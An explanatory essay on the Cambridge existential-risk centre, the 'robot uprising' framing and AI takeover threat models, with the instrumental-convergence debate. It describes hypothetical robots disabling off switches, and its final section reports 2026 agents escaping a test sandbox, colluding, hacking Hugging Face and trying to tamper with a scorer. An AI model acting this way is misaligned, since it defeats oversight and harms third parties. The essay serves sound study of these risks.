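# Proposals to study the risk of a robot uprising, and how that risk has been framed

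## The Cambridge proposal of 2012 and the terms it needs

In November 2012 the BBC ran a news story headlined *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, illustrated with the robot from *The Terminator*. The story said that Cambridge academics were going to study the risk. In a robot uprising, many machines act together, by force, against human control, in pursuit of aims their owners did not give them. Novelists and film-makers had imagined such events for decades. Since 2012, universities, think tanks and governments have studied versions of the same risk, usually under more sober names such as loss of control.

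The proposal was broader than the headline. On 25 November the University of Cambridge announced that three people wanted to found a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which would look at several technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks to the human species. Huw Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, had written a book about catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. Jaan Tallinn was a software engineer and a co-founder of Skype. They had a website and a list of distinguished advisers, but no employees yet.

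The plan began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, which Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He was sharing the cab with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence (AI) as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard the suggestion that AI might be dangerous, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone from the software business. Back in Cambridge, he introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had given most attention to biotechnology in his own work.

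The founders did not agree on what was most likely to kill everybody. Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, though he saw no good grounds for confidence either. Rees told io9, a science and science-fiction website, that it would be premature to pick one threat over another. By the time Brooke Gladstone of WNYC Studios asked Rees for his lowest-probability existential risk, the press had presented his centre as an institute for the study of killer robots. He replied, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know."

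### How the headline arose

The BBC listed biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change as the centre's four subjects. It left out AI, which is odd in a story about robots. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* quoted what seems to be the source of the list, a passage on the founders' website that names the same subjects in the same order but puts progress in AI first. The BBC may have dropped AI by accident, or may have thought that the paragraphs about robots covered it. Either way, a careful reader would have concluded that the centre planned to study a robot uprising and four subjects unrelated to robots.

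Other outlets kept AI and changed the rest. Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012), in *New Scientist*, began its list with robots that escape human control. *The Sun* announced a centre for "Terminator studies" that would examine the "four greatest threats" to humanity. Its story is still available as Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, on a page now dated 2015. Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), which credits the *Daily Mail*, lists the same four threats.

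| Who gave the list | Subjects, in the order given |
|---|---|
| CSER's website, as quoted by HuffPost UK | AI; biotechnology and artificial life; nanotechnology; extreme climate change |
| University of Cambridge | Biotechnology and nanotechnology; extreme climate change; AI |
| BBC | Biotechnology; artificial life; nanotechnology; climate change |
| Coghlan | Robots that escape our control; nuclear war; plagues designed in laboratories; climate change |
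| *The Sun*, via Fox News | AI; climate change; nuclear war; rogue biotechnology |
| Rees, speaking to WNYC Studios | Nuclear war; bioterror; pandemics; cyberterrorism; climate change; "perhaps" computer networks with a mind of their own |

Neither the university's list nor the website's includes nuclear war. Rees put it first in his own list, so the newspapers may have taken it from him.

The BBC paraphrased the scientists as saying that it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of a potential robot uprising. It quoted only the word "dangerous", which was Price's. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, a story for the Associated Press, quoted him at greater length. Price said that people tend to regard the worry as "flakey", but that since nobody knows how serious the risks are or how soon they might arrive, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". The concerns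 were that computers might become cleverer than people and take over the world. "Robot uprising" is not an absurd paraphrase of that, but it adds robots and a revolt, neither of which Price had mentioned.

It is unclear which news agency Price spoke to. The BBC credited his remarks to Agence France-Presse (AFP), but the wording matches the Associated Press story, which CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence be the end of us?* also carried. The Philippine Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) printed the same text beside an AFP photograph of a robot, which suggests one way the remarks could have been credited to the wrong agency. Price may instead have talked to both agencies.

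On 26 November, Waibel's *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (2012) copied the BBC's paraphrase onto the robotics site Robohub. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) reported that Price himself had warned against dismissing concerns of a robot uprising in an interview with AFP. The same article took the four subjects from the BBC's list and used the tabloids' label for them, the "four greatest threats" to humanity. AI was not one of the four, although the article's title referred to the Terminator.

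Neither the founders' quoted remarks in this coverage nor the university's announcement contains the word "uprising". Metro's *Hasta la vista, humanity... Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?* (2012) attributed it to an outsider, Massimo Barbato, whom it described as an AI expert. Asked what form the attack would take, he said that a robot uprising would probably begin with a computer virus. The evidence that the founders didn't use the term is fairly solid for Price and Rees, who both gave interviews or wrote at length and chose other words every time. It is less certain for Tallinn, who reached the newspapers mostly through Price's story about the taxi.

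Reporters were only partly to blame for this. The university's announcement named several risks but was mostly about AI. It opened with the mathematician I. J. Good, who had predicted in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, and it repeated Tallinn's remark about dying in an AI accident. The founders also wanted the attention. A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied similar risks, wrote in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on the forum Less Wrong, that the founders had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign that week.

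Another participant in that discussion went through 16 of the resulting news stories. Eight carried a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only *New Scientist* had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Wendy Grossman had a similar experience on the radio. In net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012), she described a half-hour discussion of the new centre that focused on killer robots, though she thought synthetic biology was the more immediate danger. Rees seems to have taken it in good humour. He told Gladstone that pictures of film robots gave the affair "all the ingredients of a good story".

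### The film and the worry

The pictures came from the 1984 film *The Terminator*, in which a computer network named Skynet, built for the US military, becomes self-aware, decides that people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. When the survivors begin to win under a leader named John Connor, Skynet sends a terminator, an armoured machine covered in human flesh, back in time to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, dies protecting her, and she crushes the machine in a factory press.

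Price was worried instead about indifferent machines. Once people are no longer the smartest things around, he told Hui, their fate may depend on "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". In the *Sun* story he spoke of intelligences "simply indifferent to us". He described a competition in which computers would start to direct resources towards their own goals, at the expense of human concerns such as a sustainable environment. Such competition would not require a declared war or robot bodies. In the university's announcement, he compared the danger to the one people pose to gorillas. People are not actively hostile to gorillas, he said, but are driving them to extinction by arranging the world to suit themselves.

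The founders argued that uncertainty about such a remote-sounding possibility was one reason to spend money investigating it rather than wait.

### What the centre became

The founders did establish their centre. According to CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the headlines, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen. In 2015 the centre helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, with thousands of signatures, supporting research into safe and beneficial AI. In 2016 it launched a sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years. Both now belong to a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023, according to its *About* page, and still listed CSER as one of its three centres in 2026.

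AI is one of four research areas that CSER names, alongside biological risks, environmental risks, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. CSER gives no percentages, so AI may account for more or less than a quarter of its work. A March 2026 copy of its home page, kept by Longterm Wiki, shows its four newest publications. Two concern AI, one about its use in acquiring biological weapons and the other about its effects on universities. The other two deal with people fleeing a volcanic eruption and the consequences of overshooting 1.5 °C of global warming. Four papers are too few to establish AI's share of the work, but they suggest that CSER is not mainly a center for studying robot uprisings.

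Even most of CSER's AI work is only distantly related to a robot uprising. CSER's *Risks from artificial intelligence* describes research on technical safety, security and governance, and on using AI against climate change and pandemics. Its reading list includes reports on governing the computing power that AI needs and on testing AI models for extreme risks, and a paper on designing a safer system for treating sepsis.

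### The vocabulary

A hypothetical example in Price's 2013 essay illustrates several terms used in this field. The software running an automated furniture factory has one simple goal, to produce as much furniture as it can. It works out that it could greatly increase output by taking control of resources that people need to stay alive. *Misalignment* is this kind of mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. It can happen without the machine having any ill will or, as Price points out, any ability to do philosophy.

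Misalignment does not always end in disaster. If the owners notice that the factory has ordered every tree in Sweden and switch it off, they lose a few hours and perhaps a deposit. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This would happen if the factory's software locked the owners out, or kept running from copies they could not find.

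The factory's software is also an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Another example is a program that, when asked to arrange a trip to Oslo, searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays. A chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not acting as an agent.

*The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price's written evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2016, defined *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human being can. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, but it could do nothing else, so it lacked the breadth of an AGI. An AGI could learn Go and also do accounts and negotiate a lease. Definitions vary a good deal, and people who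 disagree about how close AGI is are sometimes using the term to mean different things.

The meaning of *existential risk* has shifted a little since 2012. Price used the term, roughly, for catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", which left out asteroids and volcanoes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, speaking as CSER's executive director in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, defined it more simply as a threat that might wipe out humanity. Today it usually means a risk, from any cause, of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that could kill everyone would pose such a risk. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would not meet the definition if the survivors rebuilt, though it would be among the worst events in history.

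An *autonomous weapon* is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. An example is a drone that circles over a battlefield and dives on whatever its software recognises as an enemy radar. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in the same month as the Cambridge announcement. HuffPost UK linked the two, citing the call as evidence that fear of a robotic uprising was "not an isolated concern", although the drone in the example is doing what its owners want.

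## What would count as a robot uprising

A drone that destroys the radar its owners sent it to destroy is not rebelling. A harder case would be a foreign government seizing control of a million household robots and marching them into the street. Newspapers and the people there would probably call this a robot uprising. Whether they were right would depend on which features of *The Terminator* are essential to an uprising.

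### Seven claims in the Terminator scenario

The Terminator scenario combines seven claims: the machines have bodies, act together, have their own aims, are conscious, hate people, strike suddenly and win. Only the first three are needed for an event to count as a robot uprising.

Bodies matter because an uprising involves force, and force takes something that can push, block or shoot. The body could be a driverless lorry or a crane as well as a humanoid robot. Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, has almost no body of its own, but it controls many machines that have one.

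A robot uprising requires joint action, so a lone robot injuring its owner would not count. A single network directing many machines, like Skynet, would count, and so would a thousand independent robots that agreed on a plan by radio. Doing the same thing at the same moment is not enough, since a thousand alarm clocks can go off at seven without any coordination.

Aims are the hardest part to define. They have to be aims that no person gave the machines, not just aims that their owners did not give them, because someone who steals a robot and sends it to rob a bank also gives it an aim that its owner did not. The definition also has to cover whatever the machines use force for, not only their original task. The owners of Price's furniture factory asked for furniture, but not by any means whatever. If only the original order counted, the factory could fight off an army without that counting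 as an uprising.

A rough test is whether anyone, owner or thief, could call the machines off. If so, they are working for that person. Some cases are less clear. If a man orders his robots to make him rich by any means and approves of the results, that looks more like a crime committed using robots than an uprising, at least until he tells them to stop and they continue.

Machines could hold a power station as firmly as Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, without feeling anything or hating anyone. Whether they would ever have a reason to try is a separate question. An uprising can also be slow or unsuccessful. The slave revolt that created Haiti lasted more than twelve years, Spartacus's revolt was defeated, and Skynet is losing its war against humans.

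Whether a robot uprising succeeds matters a great deal for existential risk, since a defeated uprising would be unlikely to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A person could expect several robot uprisings this century and no existential catastrophe without contradicting themselves.

### What the word "uprising" brings with it

Robots rebelled in the play that gave them their name, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The word "robot" derives from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the English stage version of 1923, an island factory sells robots for 150 dollars each, and one of its managers says a robot can replace two and a half workmen. Helena Glory, a president's daughter, arrives on behalf of a Humanity League that wants to liberate the robots and pay them wages, and the managers laugh at the idea.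 Ten years later the robots seize the world's firearms, railways, ships and radio stations and issue a manifesto ordering the death of every human being.

The factory makes these robots from artificial living matter and their nerves in a spinning mill, so they are not machines in the ordinary sense. In *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, which *Science Fiction Studies* printed in 1996, Čapek later complained about the popular notion that robots have metal limbs and innards of wire and cogwheels.

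The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* resemble a class of servants. Radius, who becomes their leader, says he wants no master and wants to be master over people. When the robots storm the factory, they spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

The word "uprising" still suggests that the machines rank below people and have a grievance, perhaps a just one. It does not suit the indifferent machines that worried Price. In his comparison with gorillas, people are not staging an uprising, because they were never the gorillas' servants. Skynet also fits the word awkwardly, because a military network that turns against its own side is more like a mutinous general than a slave.

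The word "uprising" conveys that people once had control and that the machines broke it by force. Čapek described the matter more broadly, telling the London *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", as Jordan recounts in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. His description is closer to the modern phrase "loss of control" than to a slave revolt.

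In Čapek's play, several disasters come before the revolt. Now and then a robot drops what it is carrying, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", blame a mechanical fault and send the robot to a stamping mill. Helena suspects that it is a sort of revolt. In America, workmen smash robots, so other people give the robots guns. Governments then turn robots into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens, evidently on their commander's orders, and that robot infantry in Madrid has fired on a crowd. People stop having children, and one of the factory's scientists connects this with people having become superfluous. Apart from the cramp, all of this happens while the robots are still obeying people.

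Domin, the general manager, briefly believes that the revolt has failed, and he already has a plan to prevent another. He will build a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language that will hate the robots from every other factory. He plans to stop robots from acting together rather than make them more contented or less clever, because he sees joint action as the easiest part of an uprising to prevent.

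### Events that resemble an uprising

An *AI takeover* is the seizure of decisive power over human affairs by AI systems, with or without robot bodies. A takeover by software alone would have to work through people. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out in a research note on robotics that AI systems still depend mostly on people to cause physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. Some people would cooperate with an AI system. Coefficient Giving mentions cases in which individuals came to believe that one was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

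Software might seize power in this way without robots, but it would probably need them to keep it, because the power stations would still need repairs. Coefficient Giving cites an argument by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, that no takeover can last unless the AI systems can maintain themselves without people. Čapek's robots learn too late that they depend on people. They kill everyone who knew how robots are made, and Helena has burnt the formula. Eight million robots die within a year, and the rest beg a builder to work out the formula again.

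A *hijacked robot* is one that someone other than its owner has taken control of. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from AI systems with bodies, describes how this could happen to robots that run on language models. Such robots inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which an attacker finds words that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The attacker might then make the robot set off explosives or run into people. Many of these robots also take instructions from what they see, so a carefully designed scene in front of the camera might work as well as words. A crowd of hijacked robots would have bodies and could act together, but they would be serving the hijacker's aims.

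The plotters of a coup may be authorized to command the robots they use, even though they have no right to seize the government. Perlo and colleagues mention a coup involving robots only in passing, as a possible result of concentrated economic power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why robots would help. Governments have always needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup, and automated forces would weaken both checks. Here too, the robots have no aims of their own. Because an uprising requires robots to disobey, making them more obedient would reduce that risk, but it might increase the risk of a coup, which depends on robots following the plotters' orders.

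In a mass malfunction, the robots neither act together nor pursue aims. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to get free. They also cite reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. Their classification has no separate category for an uprising. It divides physical harm into purposeful harm, which people cause by misusing robots, and accidental harm, which covers misaligned behaviour as well as broken hardware. A robot army that turned on its owners would presumably count as an accident. That makes some sense, since nobody would have intended it, but the robots might have no broken parts.

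### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually and permanently lose control of their civilisation without a battle, even if AI improved in small steps and no group of AI systems ever plotted to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive.

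If AI did most work better and more cheaply, institutions would depend less and less on people. Firms that insisted on human supervision would lose business to competitors that didn't. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less need to please its citizens, as is already true of governments with large oil revenues. Using one institution to fix another might only move the problem. For example, if the state paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

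Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Such a process could plausibly end in human extinction.

This sort of decline involves no joint action or force, and it may not involve misbehaving machines. Each AI system could carry out its instructions correctly while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with uprisings by humans. The threat of revolution has long restrained governments, but a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect.

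In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In her account, a single superintelligent system starts the event, the disruption quickly reaches almost every part of society, and nothing counteracts it. An accumulative risk comes from many AI systems that each cause smaller, local disruptions. These disruptions interact and slowly weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

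In her example, set in 2040, years of convincing fakes, mass surveillance, hacked household devices and unemployment have left people poor and distrustful. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off the electricity on three continents. Because these earlier problems have already weakened society, the blackout leads to market crashes and riots, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

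Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but not that the world cannot recover from it.

Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easily confused. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, which is Kasirzadeh's idea, but illustrates it with AI displacing workers until they cannot afford to survive, which is closer to Kulveit's. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's account, but in Kulveit's the economy may keep growing for purposes that have nothing to do with people, so someone watching for failing power grids would miss the disempowerment.

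A war like the one in *The Terminator* would be a decisive catastrophe. An uprising could also be the final trigger of an accumulative one, roughly as happens in *R.U.R.*, where humans have already stopped reproducing when the robots attack.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every feedback making matters worse. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and argue that companies with growing economic power would turn policy and public opinion against them. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Jedlička's criticism is stronger if it is limited to how little room either account leaves for resistance to succeed. He thinks that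 the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off a major social conflict before the AI arrives. If he is right, a gradual loss of influence might not stay peaceful, although the rebels would be human, like the American workmen in Čapek's play.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a state exploits a software flaw in a million household robots and uses them to barricade a rival's capital. This is a mass hijacking, not an uprising. The robots act together and use force, but they do it for the state, which could call them off. People trapped by the robots would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter more to the rival government, which could threaten the state or bargain with it. If the state ordered the robots to stop and they carried on for purposes of their own, the hijacking would have become an uprising.

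In another case, an AI agent assigned to raise output at a chain of factories takes control of forty of them. It bolts the doors, parks forklifts across the gates and keeps the staff away from the switches, without harming anyone. This is still an uprising, because the agent makes physical machines act together and uses force to shut out the owners, which nobody told it to do. Force need not injure anyone, and soldiers who occupy a parliament without firing a shot have still used it. If the agent had seized the factories through software alone, by changing the passwords and redirecting the money, this would not count as a robot uprising.

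In a final case, every delivery robot in a city stops after a faulty update. Some of them block ambulances, and patients die. This is a mass malfunction, because a shared fault stopped the robots and they had no plan or aim in blocking the ambulances. It might take a while to be sure of that. In *R.U.R.*, Helena and the managers could not agree about Robot's Cramp even when they had the robots in front of them. A simple check would be to push one of the delivery robots out of the way. If it drove back in front of the ambulance, that would suggest it was blocking the ambulance on purpose.

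### What a study would have to measure

Each of these events would leave different evidence, so a study of "the risk from robots" would first have to choose which to assess.

| Event | What it lacks | What a study would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot uprising | Nothing | Whether robots pursue aims that nobody gave them, and whether they can coordinate and repair themselves |
| Takeover by software | Bodies | How much software can achieve through money, persuasion and human helpers |
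| Hijacked robots | Aims of their own | How easily outsiders can seize control, and how many robots share the same flaw |
| Coup by people who command robots | Aims of their own | How few people can command the robots, and who could block an order |
| Mass malfunction | Joint action and aims of their own | Failure and injury rates, and how many robots depend on the same software |
| Gradual loss of influence | Joint action and force | Labour's and AI's shares of GDP, and how much AI systems spend without supervision |

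Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure a gradual loss of human influence. Economists already track labour's share of GDP, but AI's share would need a category separate from labour and capital. There is no settled list of what to measure for an uprising. Coefficient Giving asks what a "robot army" would require technically. It suggests dexterity, long periods of independent operation, self-repair and coordination in swarms as candidates, and offers to fund people to study the question.

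The choice also affects who should monitor the risks. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators do.

Two competent studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same machines if one studied uprisings and the other studied coups. If an army of 100,000 robots always obeyed its commander and no outsider could hack it, a study of uprisings would find almost no risk. A study of coups would still have to consider whether the commander might use the robots to seize power.

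Including the film's extra claims in the definition also makes the risk look smaller, because adding a condition to an event can never make it more probable. To illustrate, suppose that each of the seven claims had an even chance of being true and that they were independent. The three essential claims would then have a 1 in 8 chance of all being true, and the full seven would have a 1 in 128 chance. In reality, the claims would not be independent, since machines that acted together would be more likely to win, so the gap would probably be narrower. Still, someone could think the events of *The Terminator* extremely unlikely without thinking the same of an uprising.

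## Whether machines would need hatred or consciousness to turn on people

A machine would not need feelings to seize a power station, but it would need a reason to try. Skynet's reason is that it regards people as a threat. Researchers who worry about an AI takeover usually have a more ordinary reason in mind. A machine might fight people for the same reason it recharges its battery, which is to finish a job.

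### The argument in four premises

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made a version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2014. It has four premises:

1. Capable AI systems pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will differ from ours.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gains resources.
4. A capable enough system could do both even if people resisted.

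If all four are true, some AI systems will have a reason to resist people and the means to do it. Staying switched on is an *instrumental goal* here, meaning that a system pursues it because it helps with another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different goals would share the same few instrumental ones.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the idea with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a goal only in the sense that a chess program has one. It picks whatever actions lead to coffee, and if the kitchen door is locked, it tries another door. Companies have good commercial reasons to build machines like this, since a robot that needs an order for every step saves little work. Goldstein (2025) points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that OpenAI, in its charter, describes its aim as "highly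 autonomous systems" that do most valuable work better than people.

The robot's goal will probably differ somewhat from the one its makers intended. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by writing a goal into it, and the system learns something that fits the rewards. If they reward the robot for every full cup that reaches a particular desk, it may learn to take full cups from the other desks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course.

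Suppose somebody switches the robot off on one errand in a hundred. It would deliver the coffee 99% of the time if it left its switch alone, and every time if it disabled the switch. The gain is tiny, but a robot that values only delivering coffee has nothing to weigh against it. Money, spare batteries and keys to the building would also help it make deliveries.

An ordinary coffee robot could not do much about any of this, because a person could easily stop it. It would be dangerous only if it could foresee that people would object and then hide its plans, copy itself or command other machines. The first three premises can therefore be true of a harmless machine.

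The argument does not rely on hatred or consciousness, though they might still matter. Goldstein suggests that if people kept capable AI systems as slaves, the systems would have a strong incentive to start a civil war, and a machine that could suffer might also have a grievance. But proof that a machine felt nothing would not be a reason to trust it with control of a power station.

### The objection from evolution

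The best-known objection comes from Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American* in September 2019. They think that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence, they say, is only a means to an end and, like horns, does not produce a wish to rule. The confusion is natural in a species descended from violent primates, among whom cleverness helped an animal gain status and have offspring.

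Zador and LeCun argue that animals try to survive because natural selection built the instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct unless somebody gives them one, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Zador and LeCun accept that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but expect the robots to remain under human command.

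Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. The males of both species do fight over females, which leads Zador and LeCun to connect dominance with testosterone rather than intelligence. These examples are decent evidence against the idea that any intelligent creature will want power for its own sake. They are weaker evidence that a machine would never want power as a means to something else, since the male elephants themselves fight for mates rather than for dominance itself.

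The objection works well against Skynet, which becomes hostile when it becomes self-aware, for no other stated reason. It is weaker against the coffee robot, whose behavior doesn't depend on a built-in survival instinct.

### Russell's coffee robot and LeCun's brakes

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell replied. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, joined in and tried to mediate. *Less Wrong* has a transcript, titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

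Russell framed his reply as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions with uncertain effects to collect as much reward as it can. In his model, the agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best strategy includes pressing the button, and Russell stressed that this involves "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

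Zador asked why anyone should think that attacking a human was the best strategy. Other humans might retaliate, or might build robots solely to protect people. In the coffee errand, suppose that pressing the button removes the 1% risk of being switched off but creates a 5% risk that other people stop the robot before it delivers the coffee. The robot should then leave everyone alone, because it would succeed 99% of the time that way and only 95% of the time by attacking.

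Russell was right about his model, and Zador was right that it leaves out retaliation. But Zador's robot refrains from attacking only because it expects to lose. If it became capable enough to cut the risk of retaliation to half a per cent, attacking would be the better strategy. Zador also said that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. That would kill no one, but people would lose control of the robot, and Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

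LeCun replied that the robot would have no further use for self-preservation once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which was true, but he asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to defeat it. He expected the specialized machine to win if both had similar computing power.

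Most of these answers are reasons to expect that people would choose better goals or win the fight, even granting that a goal gives a machine some reason to protect itself. LeCun disputed that premise only once, when he said that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. He asked why, if they weren't, orangutans don't try to dominate each other.

LeCun then said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as a sign that people can correct a bad objective. Russell said it supported his own point, because Facebook's engineers were not stupid and had still put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and dealt with them.

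LeCun identified the underlying disagreement, which was whether people might accidentally build a very powerful system with a bad objective that they could not change. He thought this unlikely because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do to a person or a corporation. But a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop its owner from changing that goal to tea. If that reason is strong and the robot is capable, people would first lose the ability to correct it.

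Bengio suspected that some of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1% might mean human extinction. He also worried that some people would leave out the safeguards through greed or stupidity, even if everyone else behaved well.

LeCun's final argument was that the debate was premature. He said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. Until someone did, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". This was reasonable at the time, but AI agents now invent strategies in the real world every day.

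By 2026 Bengio had become more worried than LeCun, whose views had not changed much. At a summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, discusses the argument that followed between him and LeCun. LeCun still seems to favour machines that have goals and built-in safeguards, as he described in 2019. Under Bengio's plan, the coffee robot would have no reason to protect its switch, but companies might find it hard to sell a robot that only makes predictions.

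### What the AI agents of 2026 were trying to do

In July, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some people called it "Skynet Day", although no robots took part. The models were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

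OpenAI let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, read about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

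The agents' motives were narrow. Within about four hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any task in the test. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer might reject an answer if it detected cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it or tamper with it. According to OpenAI, its own version of the scorer did not check for cheating in this way, so the hacking did not improve their scores.

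The agents gathered passwords, access and information that nobody had offered them, which is good evidence that AI agents will seek resources that help with a goal. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. No one had trained them to value stolen passwords for their own sake, so LeCun's view that instrumental goals are weak drives looks less plausible than it did in 2019.

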